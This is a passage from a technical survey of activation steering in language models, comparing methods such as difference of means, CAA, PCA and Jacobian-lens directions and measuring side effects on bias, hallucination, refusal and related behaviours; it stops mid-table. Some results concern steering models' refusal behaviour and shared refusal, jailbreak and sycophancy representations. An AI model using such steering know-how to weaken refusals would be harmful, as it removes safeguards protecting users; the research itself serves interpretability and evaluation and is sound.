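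The benchmark compares five methods, three of which use a difference of means. DIM scales the difference to a direction *d* of length 1 and removes the activations' component along *d* at every layer, as INLP does with a probe's readout direction. ACE, the method from *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, removes this component at one layer and then adds back its average over the negative examples. CAA uses the A/B questions and adds the vector at token positions after the user's prompt. The other two methods use principal component analysis. PCA takes the direction along which the activations from both sets vary most, while LAT takes the first principal component of the differences between randomly paired activations and adds vectors at several layers.

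DIM, ACE and CAA all start from a difference of means, so any difference in their results must come from the prompts or from how and where each method applies the direction. The comparison may also put CAA at a disadvantage, because Siu and colleagues tried only whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3 on directions of length 1, and a step of length 3 may be large in one model and negligible in another. Methods that remove a direction avoid this problem because they need no coefficient.

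Siu and colleagues ran the methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They searched every second layer from 25 to 80 per cent of the way through each model. They discarded any setting that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than 0.1.

Steering against bias was less than 20 per cent effective even where it worked, perhaps because the models already answered most of the questions well. CAA and PCA improved Llama's accuracy on extrinsic hallucination by roughly 50 per cent, but no method helped much in Gemma or Qwen. Refusal was the easiest of the three targets to change, and changing it disturbed nearly every other group.

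Entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2 per cent in every case, but entanglement with social behaviours and normative judgement exceeded 10 per cent in Llama and reached about 5 per cent in the other models. In the worst case, one social behaviour worsened by 76 per cent. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved political opinions leftwards in Gemma and rightwards in Llama. Across the hallucination experiments, the political shifts ranged from 25 per cent to the right to 28 per cent to the left. Because the direction differed between the two models, the political side effect seems to depend on the particular vector and model rather than on reducing hallucination in itself.

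Side effects also appeared between closely related behaviours. In Qwen, under one setting, reducing implicit bias could worsen explicit bias. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to reduce extrinsic hallucination, the PCA vector also reduced intrinsic hallucination, whereas the CAA vector increased it. Two vectors that produce the same improvement in the target behaviour can therefore have opposite effects on a closely related one.

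The study divides effectiveness by entanglement to compare the methods:

| Method | Hallucination: Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Bias: Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |

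A negative score means that the targeted behaviour got worse. No method scores best throughout, and the ratio favours weak interventions. An intervention that closes 7 per cent of the gap with an entanglement of 0.01 scores 7, while one that closes half the gap with an entanglement of 0.25 scores 2. LAT's high scores on bias are an example, since its absolute effect was small. The harmonic mean that Canby and colleagues use would penalise such a result.

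Siu and colleagues hypothesise that superposition explains the side effects, but say their data can't test this. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) offers some support from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It finds that refusal, jailbreak and sycophancy behaviours share internal representations, and that changing one behaviour affects another asymmetrically. The linear formula for side effects allows this asymmetry, because steering A changes B by *w*(B) · *δ*(A), steering B changes A by *w*(A) · *δ*(B), and the two need not be equal.

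### Failures that fluency and knowledge tests miss

Researchers often check a steering vector by testing whether the model still writes fluently and passes a knowledge test. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, argue that this covers only the first of three kinds of selectivity, which they call specificity. General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means preserving behaviour closely related to the target. Robustness specificity means preserving that related behaviour even when the inputs are misleading or unusual.

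Goyal and Daumé wanted models to follow a supplied text when it contradicts what the model learned in training. The questions come from a dataset called NQSwap. For example, one passage states that the Duke Blue Devils won the 1994 college basketball championship, which the Arkansas Razorbacks actually won. Given this passage, the steered model should answer "Duke". The test of control specificity is whether it still answers "Arkansas" without any passage. For the robustness test, Goyal and Daumé wrote passages on the same topic that don't answer the question, such as one about Kentucky winning in 1996. The model should answer "Arkansas" with these passages too.

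They built the vectors from 256 training examples and chose the layer, token position and strength on 100 more. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after steering with a difference of means:

| Model | Changed fact in passage | No passage | Distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.04 |
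| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.01 |

Steering had the intended effect and barely changed answers given without a passage, but performance fell sharply when a distracting passage was included. Goyal and Daumé report absolute losses of 0.10 to 0.25 across all five methods they tested. These figures understate the damage in the three models that already performed poorly before steering, including Qwen, which lost 21 of its 25 percentage points, and Gemma, which lost 13 of its 14.

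The usual checks would not have revealed that the steering vector weakened performance on adversarial inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector slightly improved fluency, raised accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU from 0.55 to 0.62 and left mathematical reasoning unchanged. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and again ordinary behaviour stayed mostly intact while performance on adversarial inputs worsened.

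Changes in wording are unlikely to explain these losses. They could also lower the scores, because an answer must match the expected one exactly, but accuracy without a passage is scored the same way and hardly changed. Copying from the distracting passage is the obvious explanation, but the scores can't confirm it because they don't record which wrong answers the model gave.

The vectors may have failed because of their training examples. In each contrasting pair, the passage contains the answer the researchers want, so "use the passage if it answers the question" and "use the passage" fit the pairs equally well. Taking the difference of means does not favour the narrower rule. On this reading, the vector changed the concept that the examples defined, but they defined it too broadly. Whether the result counts as a side effect then depends on what the researcher meant to target, much as RAVEL's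 scores depend on whether a change of country should also change the continent.

Some studies still use MMLU scores as their main evidence of selectivity. Siddique and colleagues report that steering vectors lowered MMLU scores less than three other ways of reducing bias. But in SteeringSafety, reasoning changed least of all the groups, even when social behaviours and political opinions changed considerably, so a small change in MMLU gives little reassurance about behaviour closer to the target. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) found that steering often degrades performance, and recommends checking small versions of popular benchmarks and the model's perplexity on good text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text. These checks would detect vectors that damage a model broadly, but not the failure with distracting passages.

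AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025 to compare steering methods on a large scale, has a similar gap. A language model gives each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the target concept, relates to the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. This prevents a method from scoring well by repeating the concept endlessly or ignoring it.

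A steering vector for bridges could also make a model more flattering and less careful with facts. Asked for travel advice, the model might praise the user's taste, recommend a famous bridge and give the wrong opening year. This answer can get full marks on AxBench because it contains the concept, addresses the request and reads well. AxBench checks whether an answer is related to the instruction, not whether it is accurate, and none of its three scores measures flattery. Goyal and Daumé add that the benchmark's goal is to insert a concept even where it doesn't belong, whereas practical steering usually has to leave answers unchanged in those cases. AxBench can show that a method puts a concept into readable text, but a high score is weak evidence that the method left related concepts unchanged.

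### Stereotypes in fine-tuned models

An aggregate score can improve even when an intervention mainly affects outputs it wasn't meant to change. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues from a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared steering against social bias in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones, which have had further training. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones.

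A score could hide this. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.50 to a stereotyped completion, 0.30 to an anti-stereotyped one and 0.20 to an irrelevant one. Steering cuts the irrelevant completion to 0.05 and raises the other two proportionally, to about 0.59 and 0.36. A score based only on the anti-stereotyped completion would improve from 0.30 to 0.36, even though the stereotyped completion has also become more likely and the ratio between the two is unchanged.

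Raedler and colleagues call the missing property intervention fidelity, meaning the degree to which an intervention affects a model as intended. They suspect that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, or less evenly spread across the available directions. Unrelated behaviours would then overlap more, so a vector could more easily affect them. The behavioural result does not depend on this hypothesis. If the result holds more widely, a vector that passes researchers' tests in a pretrained model could act differently in the chat model that people use.

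### From a changed answer back to a changed concept

Behavioural tests measure what matters to someone deciding whether to deploy a steered model. A model that answers from irrelevant passages is a poor choice for summarising search results, regardless of how steering changed its activations. Behavioural tests also reflect the effects of all later layers and of every token the model has already written under the vector's influence, which a probe on one activation would miss.

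Inferring a change in concepts from a change in behaviour is much harder than the reverse. Suppose a model's correct answer leads the nearest alternative by 3 logits without a passage and by 0.8 with a distracting one. If a steering vector reduces both leads by 1 logit, to 2 and −0.2, the model still answers correctly without the passage but answers wrongly with it, even though the vector had the same effect on both leads. A vector that had no effect without the passage and a large effect with it could produce the same accuracy, but the two cases imply different things about what the vector changed.

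Recording the logits would distinguish the cases, because the lead without a passage shrinks from 3 to 2 only in the first. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) recommends that evaluations account for model likelihoods, test contexts close to the intended use, standardise comparisons across behaviours, and include baselines. Goyal and Daumé assess only the generated text and leave probabilities to later work.

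Whether a study measures text or probabilities can change its result. In the SteeringSafety experiments, about two-thirds of the steered Llama model's answers to the political questions matched neither of the options offered, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two options instead. The shifts they report are changes in these probabilities, and a user might never see them in the model's written answers.

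Even complete logits wouldn't be enough to identify which concept steering changed. A vector that makes a model less sycophantic could have lowered its tendency to agree, its politeness or its confidence that the user is right, and any of these changes could produce the same answers on a sycophancy test. A concept can also shift inside the model without changing any test answers. For this reason, Siu and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and make no claim about mechanisms. Linking a side effect to a concept would require probing or patching the steered activations, and both methods have the limits described in earlier sections.

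### What the remedies cost

The easiest way to reduce side effects is to steer less strongly. Under the linear formula, halving *α* halves the change in every concept, so the ratio of side effect to target effect stays the same. Behaviour can still improve because an answer changes only when one option overtakes another. In the example above, steering with half the vector would leave the correct answer ahead by 0.3 when the distracting passage is present, so the answer would stay correct. However, some target answers that change at full strength would no longer change.

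The Kullback–Leibler divergence filter in SteeringSafety similarly excludes layers and coefficients that change ordinary outputs too much. When Siu and colleagues removed it, steering became more effective on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter therefore reduces side effects considerably while somewhat weakening the effect on the target. It compares only next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions, so it can let through a vector that acts mainly on unusual prompts.

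Another approach is to include the behaviour that should stay the same when building the vector. Goyal and Daumé added questions without a passage, paired with their original answers, to the positive examples. For a difference of means, this has an awkward consequence. If half the positive examples are of this new kind, the vector becomes

*v* = ½[*h*(passage, new answer) − *h*(passage, old answer)] + ½[*h*(no passage, old answer) − *h*(passage, old answer)]

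The second half contrasts prompts that lack a passage with prompts that include one, so the examples meant to protect a behaviour introduce another difference. Goyal and Daumé compared vectors built with and without such examples in the refusal task and found no clear benefit from including them.

They also tested partial orthogonalisation, which computes one direction for the target and another for the behaviour to preserve, subtracts some of their overlap and removes the resulting direction from the activations. On the passage task, the models resisted distraction no better overall than with the plain difference of means. With a distracting passage, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.22 in accuracy, compared with 0.21 for the difference of means, and Qwen lost 0.20, compared with 0.21. This may be because perpendicular steering vectors can still change each other's concepts, as noted earlier.

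Conditional steering leaves the vector alone and restricts when it acts. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, in *Steering Without Side Effects*, describe classifying inputs as potentially problematic and steering only on those. SteeringSafety uses a gate called CAST, which applies the vector only if the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and a condition vector *c* exceeds a threshold *τ*:

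*h′* = *h* + *αv* if cos(*h*(prompt), *c*) > *τ*, and *h′* = *h* otherwise

The gate can be used when removing a direction as well as when adding one. Siu and colleagues used it in place of the divergence limit. On hallucination, the gated setting was usually the most effective of their three, with only slightly more entanglement than the filtered version. In Gemma, conditional DIM reduced hallucination by 54.5 per cent on questions about passages that contradict themselves. On refusal, the gated setting kept the effect of unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of the filtered version. It did worse on bias, because the bias questions resemble ordinary instructions and the gate opened too often.

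These gains reflect the gate more than the vector. A closed gate leaves the model unchanged, and SteeringSafety generates text without random sampling, so an answer on an unrelated test should change only if the gate opened there. This happened in Llama, where conditional steering against intrinsic hallucination still made the model more explicitly biased and worse at moral judgements. Once the gate opens, the whole vector is applied, including any other concepts it contains.

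A gate would probably not prevent the failures with distracting passages either, although neither study tested this. A gate for that task should open when a prompt contains a passage, so it would also open for distracting passages. To stay closed for them, it would have to detect whether the passage answers the question, a distinction the contrastive examples left out.

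## Direct comparisons of gradient-derived and contrastive directions

Two steering vectors may behave differently because one comes from a gradient and the other from a contrast, or because a researcher added one at a greater strength or to different layers. Separate studies of each method don't show which explanation is correct. Several studies from 2026 compare directions or ways of applying them within one model, and most take their gradient-derived directions from a tool called the Jacobian lens.

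### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built the lens to find out which words an activation disposes a model to say, either at once or later in the text. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. It lists how much each number in one vector changes for a small increase in each number of another. Here, the first vector is the activation after the last layer and the second is the activation *h* at an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

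*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*)/∂*h*(*t*), over prompts, positions *t* and positions *t′* ≥ *t*

The Jacobian for a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to mention a concept with how it uses the concept in that prompt. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep only the general tendency.

The output matrix then connects *J* to words. If *γ* is the output vector of a token, the lens scores that token by *γ* · *Jh*, leaving aside the final normalisation. This equals *v* · *h*, where

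*v* = *Jᵀγ*

Each layer has one such vector for every token in the vocabulary. An older tool, the logit lens, omits *J* and compares *h* with *γ* directly. This works poorly in early layers because they represent words differently from the final layer.

The vector *v* is the gradient of the averaged score, so adding it to an activation is a gradient step. It is the same for every input, like a contrastive vector, whereas the direction in an attack on a nonlinear probe depends on the input. But *v* measures how later layers respond to a change, while a contrastive vector measures a difference between inputs. Like a probe's weights, *v* is a readout direction, so adding it is not guaranteed to change only one concept.

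Gurnee and colleagues also tried variants of the lens. They counted only effects on the current position, held attention patterns fixed while computing the derivatives, and changed the number of prompts. Their qualitative results stayed the same.

### What a coordinate swap leaves alone

To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two coordinates of the activation. Let *v*(s) and *v*(t) be the vectors of the source and target tokens, such as "France" and "China". The researchers write the activation as

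*h* = *c*(s) *v*(s) + *c*(t) *v*(t) + remainder

where the remainder is perpendicular to both token vectors. They then exchange *c*(s) and *c*(t) and leave the remainder as it was. Subtracting the old activation from the new one gives

*δ* = (*c*(s) − *c*(t)) (*v*(t) − *v*(s))

A swap therefore always moves the activation along the difference between the two token vectors, and the activation determines only how far it moves. This vector difference is the gradient of the averaged logit of "China" minus the averaged logit of "France", so the direction is related to the logit-difference gradient that Khorasani and colleagues used.

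Suppose that *v*(s) = (1, 0, 0), *v*(t) = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *h* = (5.6, 0.8, 2). The coordinates are 5 for France and 1 for China, and the remainder is (0, 0, 2). After the swap, the activation is (4, 4, 2).

The swap can change other concepts even though it leaves the remainder untouched. If a later layer reads a non-target concept B along (0, 0.6, 0.8), the reading rises from 2.08 to 4, because this direction overlaps with the plane of the swap. The reading stays the same only if the direction overlaps equally with both token vectors, or with neither. The swap therefore doesn't change what "France" and "China" have in common, such as being a country, but adding *v*(t) alone would strengthen it.

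If the two token vectors are equally long, a swap is a reflection, so the activation keeps its length (6 in the example). The next normalisation then doesn't shrink the readings of unrelated concepts, whereas it can after a researcher adds a long steering vector. This no longer holds if the researcher doubles the change made by the swap.

### How often the swaps worked

The swaps could redirect reasoning about concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". After Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vectors for "spider" and "ant", it answered "6". They tested 50 questions of this kind, swapping each concept with a randomly chosen one from the same category. The answer that fits the new concept became the most probable in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5,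 and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals' vectors could produce this result without any reasoning if the vector for "ant" contained some of the vector for "6", because the swap would then insert the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the two answers and comparing the layers at which each swap worked. The animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, which would be odd if it worked only by inserting the answer. This is good evidence against that overlap, but the comparison doesn't show whether the swap changed other things the model associates with ants.

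In another experiment, the researchers swapped one country for another and asked for its capital, language or continent. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when they doubled the size of the change. Failures were concentrated where the source concept was only weakly present in the activation. This follows from the formula for *δ*, in which a small difference between *c*(s) and *c*(t) produces a small step whatever the direction, so part of the failure was due to step size.

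The test also differs from RAVEL because here the language and continent are supposed to change with the country. A high success rate means that many later computations use the swapped representation, but it can't show whether the swap separates one attribute of a country from another.

### A contrastive vector split into two parts

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to decompose contrastive vectors. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each resulting vector with a positive combination of 16 token vectors. They call the set of such sparse combinations the J-space. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the contrastive vector's variance.

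The researchers swapped concepts along each part separately. In one task, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. For this task, they scaled all changes to the same size. For 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, they built the contrastive vectors from prompts that imply the same concept in different words. They used 25 token vectors, which covered roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

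| Direction of the swap | Naming an item: target in the top 5 | Unspoken step: target answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Contrastive vector, part in the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Contrastive vector, remaining part | 5% | 28% |
| Remaining part, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming task, the operator and the size of the change were the same for both parts of the contrastive vector, so their different results come from their directions. The task favors the lens, because the lens vectors are derived from effects on output tokens and the task is scored on output tokens. The results for unspoken steps are therefore more informative, and even there the small part of the contrastive vector produced most of the effect.

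The variance figures also affect how one compares steering strengths. A component with 6.5 per cent of a vector's variance has √0.065, or about a quarter, of its length. Adding a contrastive vector of length 4 therefore moves the activation by about 1 within the J-space and by nearly 3.9 outside it. The part outside contributes little to the target but may affect other computations, so contrastive steering could cause many side effects. These experiments didn't measure how many occur.

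### Another meaning of "selectivity"

Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-space as selective, meaning that only some of the model's processing depends on it. In one test, they gave Sonnet 4.5 passages without naming the language and replaced, for example, "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the Spanish passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer about the language but left the continuations largely unchanged.

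This is a claim about which computations use a representation. The experiment provides little evidence about selectivity in the sense of sparing non-target concepts. The target concept here is the language of the passage. If the model continues in Spanish after the swap, some of its later layers still have access to the original value, so the result is closer to an incomplete change than to a selective one. A test of side effects would measure whether the swap altered the model's reading of other concepts, such as the passage's topic or tense.

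The same goes for an experiment in which they injected the vector for "lightning" while the model read the user's message. The model reported lightning when asked what thought it had detected, but didn't say the word earlier in its reply. The vector therefore had its effect at the appropriate moment, but this doesn't show whether it also disturbed other thoughts.

### Class means and Jacobian directions at equal strength

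Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, compared the two kinds of direction more directly. They connected an existing image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only a small network between the two. For a picture of a dog, they added a direction for "cat" to the activations at the image positions showing the dog. They tried four directions:

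| Direction | How Lee and colleagues obtained it |
|---|---|
| Jacobian | Gradient of the logit for "cat" with respect to the activation, averaged over 23 images |
| Class mean | Mean activation for held-out cat images minus the mean for dog images |
| Unembedding row | Output vector of "cat", with no correction for the layers in between |
| Random | Random numbers |

The researchers scaled every direction to 0.2 times the average length of the activations they were changing. With the Jacobian direction, the logit for "cat" overtook the one for "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 image-layer combinations, and the written answers changed too. No other direction did this in more than one combination. The effect also appeared when the researchers changed cat to dog instead, rephrased the question or used other kinds of objects. Adding the Jacobian direction at the positions of the question instead of the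 image had no effect.

The layer, positions and strength were the same for all four, so the difference must come from the direction. The comparison with the unembedding row is especially well controlled, because it uses the same word and model and differs only in that the row doesn't account for the intervening layers.

The result for the class mean is harder to interpret because it covers only one strength. If a quarter of a contrastive vector's length lay in the J-space in GLM-5.2, as in the Claude models, a strength of 0.2 would amount to only about 0.05 there. A class mean added at 0.8 might then change the answer too, but with a much larger disturbance outside the J-space. Lee and colleagues' result supports the claim that the contrastive direction is less efficient, but doesn't establish that it can't change the answer.

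After the change from dog to cat, GLM-5.2 still reported one non-target concept, the animal's colour, correctly in 11 of 12 cases. This is encouraging, but with only 12 cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 62 per cent. The colour results cover only the Jacobian direction. A similar figure for the class mean would mean little at this strength, because an intervention that doesn't change the animal probably wouldn't change its colour either.

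The method failed on three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Jacobian directions changed at most one answer in 12 at any strength, and computing them separately for each image or position didn't help. All three models answered the questions correctly before steering. On some of them, the lens could identify the animal from directions that had no effect when added. The Qwen3 models differ from GLM-5.2 in family and training as well as size, so Lee and colleagues draw no conclusion about scale. Even so, a derivative taken from a model's own later layers can fail to steer that model, perhaps because the linear estimate becomes inaccurate at the strengths needed.

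### Bird images and a ratio near 1

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, report a selectivity score for both kinds of direction. They worked with DINOv3, a network that processes images as a grid of patches and also computes one summary activation for the whole image. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the summary activations of bird photographs and tried to change one of its 4,096 features at a time. The interventions acted earlier, on the activations of the patches most relevant to the feature. A decoder then turned the changed patch activations into an image, and the researchers fed this image through DINOv3 again. Selectivity is the change in the target feature divided by the average change in the others:

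*S* = |Δtarget| / mean |Δother|

A score of 1 means that the target moved no more than an average feature. The study tested 128 target features on five images each, with three kinds of direction:

- *dense gradient*, the derivative of the target feature with respect to each patch activation;
- *sparse dictionary direction*, which rebuilds that gradient from a limited number of features of a second SAE, trained on patches;
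- *contrastive mean*, the difference between the average activations of images with high and low values of the target feature.

The contrastive mean's selectivity stayed close to 1, below that of the sparse direction. It also hardly changed the target feature, either inside the network or after the round trip through the image. The low selectivity therefore reflects this weak effect on the target and isn't evidence that contrastive vectors cause unusually large side effects. One likely reason for the weak effect is that the gradient gives a separate vector for each patch of each image, while the contrastive mean averages over photographs of birds in different positions and poses. If so, the result reflects the difference between local and global directions as much as the difference between gradients and contrasts. Steering one learned feature of a bird also differs greatly from steering a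 chat model towards refusal, where differences of means often work well.

The next table compares the gradient, which had a different problem, with the sparse direction built from 256 features. Strength is the length of the change relative to the length of all patch activations taken together. Image error is the mean squared difference from a reconstruction without steering.

| Direction | Strength | Change in patches after the last layer | Target change inside the network | Target change after the round trip | Image error |
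|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense gradient | 0.01 | 4,163.9 | 180.9 | 28.7 | 0.0046 |
| Sparse | 0.01 | 441.5 | 50.7 | 12.6 | 0.000039 |
| Dense gradient | 0.03 | 16,024.6 | 342.5 | −18.5 | 0.055 |
| Sparse | 0.03 | 1,575.9 | 99.8 | 33.9 | 0.00033 |

At equal strength, the gradient changed the target feature inside the network far more than the sparse direction did, as expected of the direction of steepest increase, but it also changed everything else more. At a strength of 0.01, the gradient moved the target by 0.043 per unit of change in the final patch activations, compared with 0.115 for the sparse direction. At 0.03, the image collapsed and the target feature ended up lower than before.

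Comparing side effects at equal strength is unfair when one direction is so much more powerful. It is more useful to compare rows with a similar effect on the target after the round trip. The gradient at strength 0.01 reached 28.7 and the sparse direction at 0.03 reached 33.9, but the image error was about 14 times larger for the gradient. Gu and colleagues also compared selectivity at strengths that gave roughly equal responses. The sparse direction was still more selective once it combined more than 32 features, so this advantage comes from the direction rather than the strength.

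The sparse direction is itself derived from the gradient, *g*. Before scaling, it equals *WWᵀg*, where the columns of *W* are the dictionary vectors of the selected features. Gu and colleagues in effect took a gradient step under a different inner product, one that keeps only the directions of the selected features. When they selected features only by how strongly the target would respond, 96 per cent of a set of 128 were inactive in the relevant part of the image, and steering was less selective than with features that were both influential and active.

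The scores also depended on step size. When the researchers increased the target feature, the sparse direction was most selective at step sizes up to 0.03, but when they decreased the feature, selectivity rose with step size. The methods could therefore rank differently at different step sizes.

Like the averaged scores in earlier sections, the ratio can hide damage to one closely related feature. If one other feature changed as much as the target and the remaining 4,094 stayed the same, *S* would still be 4,095.

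### One set of directions, several operators

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, varied how a direction is used, whereas Lee and colleagues and Gu and colleagues varied the direction itself. They adapted the Jacobian lens to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text, and gave it images of national flags. They tried to change the country the model recognised, for example from Canada to Australia, to see whether this changed its answers about the country and its capital.

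Let *P* extract the part of an activation that lies along the chosen token directions for both countries. Huang and Wang compare three operators:

| Operator | What it does to the activation |
|---|---|
| Pair swap | Exchanges the coordinates of the two country names |
| Subspace replacement | *h′* = *h* − *Ph* + *Ph*(target), with *h*(target) taken from a run on the other flag |
| Ablation and injection | Removes the part along the source country's directions and adds a mean target direction at a chosen strength |

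Subspace replacement patches only part of the activation, in a subspace derived from gradients. Ablation and injection ends by adding a fixed vector, as contrastive steering does, but its directions still come from the lens.

When all three methods used only the vector for each country's name, subspace replacement and ablation with injection each changed more answers about the country than the pair swap did. The directions were the same, so the difference must come from the operator and the size of its step. The swap gives Australia the coordinate Canada had, while subspace replacement uses the value Australia has when the model sees the Australian flag, which may be larger.

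The direct question is an easy test, however, because Huang and Wang edited every layer of the language model, including the last ones, where the vector for "Australia" is almost the same as the direction that makes the model print that word. Asking for the capital is a better test, because the model has to use the new country to find another word. In their example, a pair swap changed "Canada" to "Australia" but left the capital as "Ottawa". Subspace replacement with up to 25 directions per country changed the capital to "Canberra".

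The choice of directions mattered more for the capital than for the country. Subspace replacement redirected fewer than half of the capital answers when it used about eight directions per country, taken from alternative spellings, inflections and translations of the country's name. It redirected nearly all of them with five directions chosen to reconstruct the difference between a flag's activation and the average for other countries. These five combine both approaches, because they are gradient-derived directions selected using a contrast.

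Subspace replacement kept working with larger sets of directions, while ablation and injection became less effective, suppressing the original capital more strongly but making the new one less accessible. This is probably because removing many directions also removes information the model needs to look up any capital, and adding one vector doesn't restore it. Subspace replacement instead fills every direction it clears with a value from a real run.

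A larger subspace increases the risk of side effects. The set of 25 directions for Canada includes "maple", and some of its largest weights belong to word fragments with no obvious connection to the country. As the set grows, replacing the subspace becomes more like patching the whole activation, which would transfer everything about the other flag. Huang and Wang excluded the names of capitals from the directions for the capital question, but the remaining directions may still overlap with the vector for "Canberra" and carry part of the answer. Comparing the layers at which the two kinds of swap take effect, as Gurnee and colleagues did for animals and leg counts, could help rule this out.

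The flag experiment scores only the source and target answers. One could add a question about the flag's colours. The answer should remain red and white if the intervention changes the country but not the model's perception of the flag. Running each operator with both contrastive and Jacobian directions, and asking this question each time, would compare all three families of intervention on the same test.

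### Training an intervention to spare other words

The directions in these comparisons come from a derivative, an average or a dictionary, and none of them was trained to avoid side effects. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) had already used gradients to train an intervention this way in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*. Their intervention multiplies the model's existing activation vectors by learned numbers, which can strengthen, weaken or reverse them. Gradient descent trains the numbers to swap the model's preference between two words (such as "Italy" and "France" after "Rome is in"), leave other words unaffected, and change as few activations as possible.

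On synthetic tasks, this method worked about as well as learned steering vectors while changing far less of the network. It uses the gradient to adjust the strength of existing directions instead of supplying a new one, and its second requirement makes preserving other outputs part of the objective. That requirement protects only what the loss measures, which is the scores of other words. A concept inside the network could still change if the next word didn't depend on it.

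## Experiments that change the basis

The side effects of intervening on part of an activation may come from how the network stores its concepts or from how the researcher divided the activation. To separate these causes, researchers can repeat an experiment with neurons, dictionary features and learned directions, but few measure side effects each time. The most detailed measurements cover only one kind of basis, the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

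### Steering one feature and measuring every concept

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, asked whether a feature that responds to only one concept also changes only that concept. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences, each labelled with four concepts:

| Concept | Values |
|---|---|
| Voice | active, passive |
| Tense | present, past |
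| Sentiment | positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | news, science, fantasy, other |

Because they generated the sentences, they could control which values occur together. While training the SAEs, they varied the correlation between the science domain and positive sentiment from 0 to 1.

Tests without intervention suggested that the features were well separated. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, most SAE features predicted only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the features together. However, each concept was usually spread over several features, and a probe's performance generally levelled off only once it used about 10 of them.

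To steer towards a value such as "news", Mueller and colleagues chose the feature whose activation correlated most with it and set that feature to *α* times its highest value in the training data, with *α* = 5. They then added back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so reconstruction errors could not cause the effects. (In RAVEL's SAE test, they could.) A probe on the final layer measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. This gives a matrix *S*, in which the entry *S*(*i*, *j*) is the effect of steering value *i* on value *j*. They compute two ratios from it:

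Selectivity of the feature for *i* = |*S*(*i*, *i*)| / Σ |*S*(*i*, *j*)|

Independence of *i* = |*S*(*i*, *i*)| / Σ |*S*(*j*, *i*)|

The sums cover only values *j* that belong to other concepts. Selectivity is low if the feature for "news" also changes tense or sentiment, and independence is low if the features for tense or sentiment also change "news".

Both ratios can exceed 1, because the denominator leaves out the target. They also depend on how many values the researcher includes. Suppose steering raises "news" by 2 and moves each of the seven values of voice, tense and sentiment by 0.5. Selectivity is then 2/3.5, or 0.57, although "news" moved four times as far as any other value. Including a fifth concept with three values that also moved by 0.5 would lower the selectivity of the same intervention to 0.40. Dividing by the average change in the other values, as Gu and colleagues did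 for bird images, would give 4 in both cases.

The table gives mean selectivity at two levels of correlation, with the highest value for any single feature in brackets. ReLU SAEs set negative feature values to zero, top-*k* SAEs keep only the strongest features, and shift SAEs learn from differences between pairs of activations.

| SAE type | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
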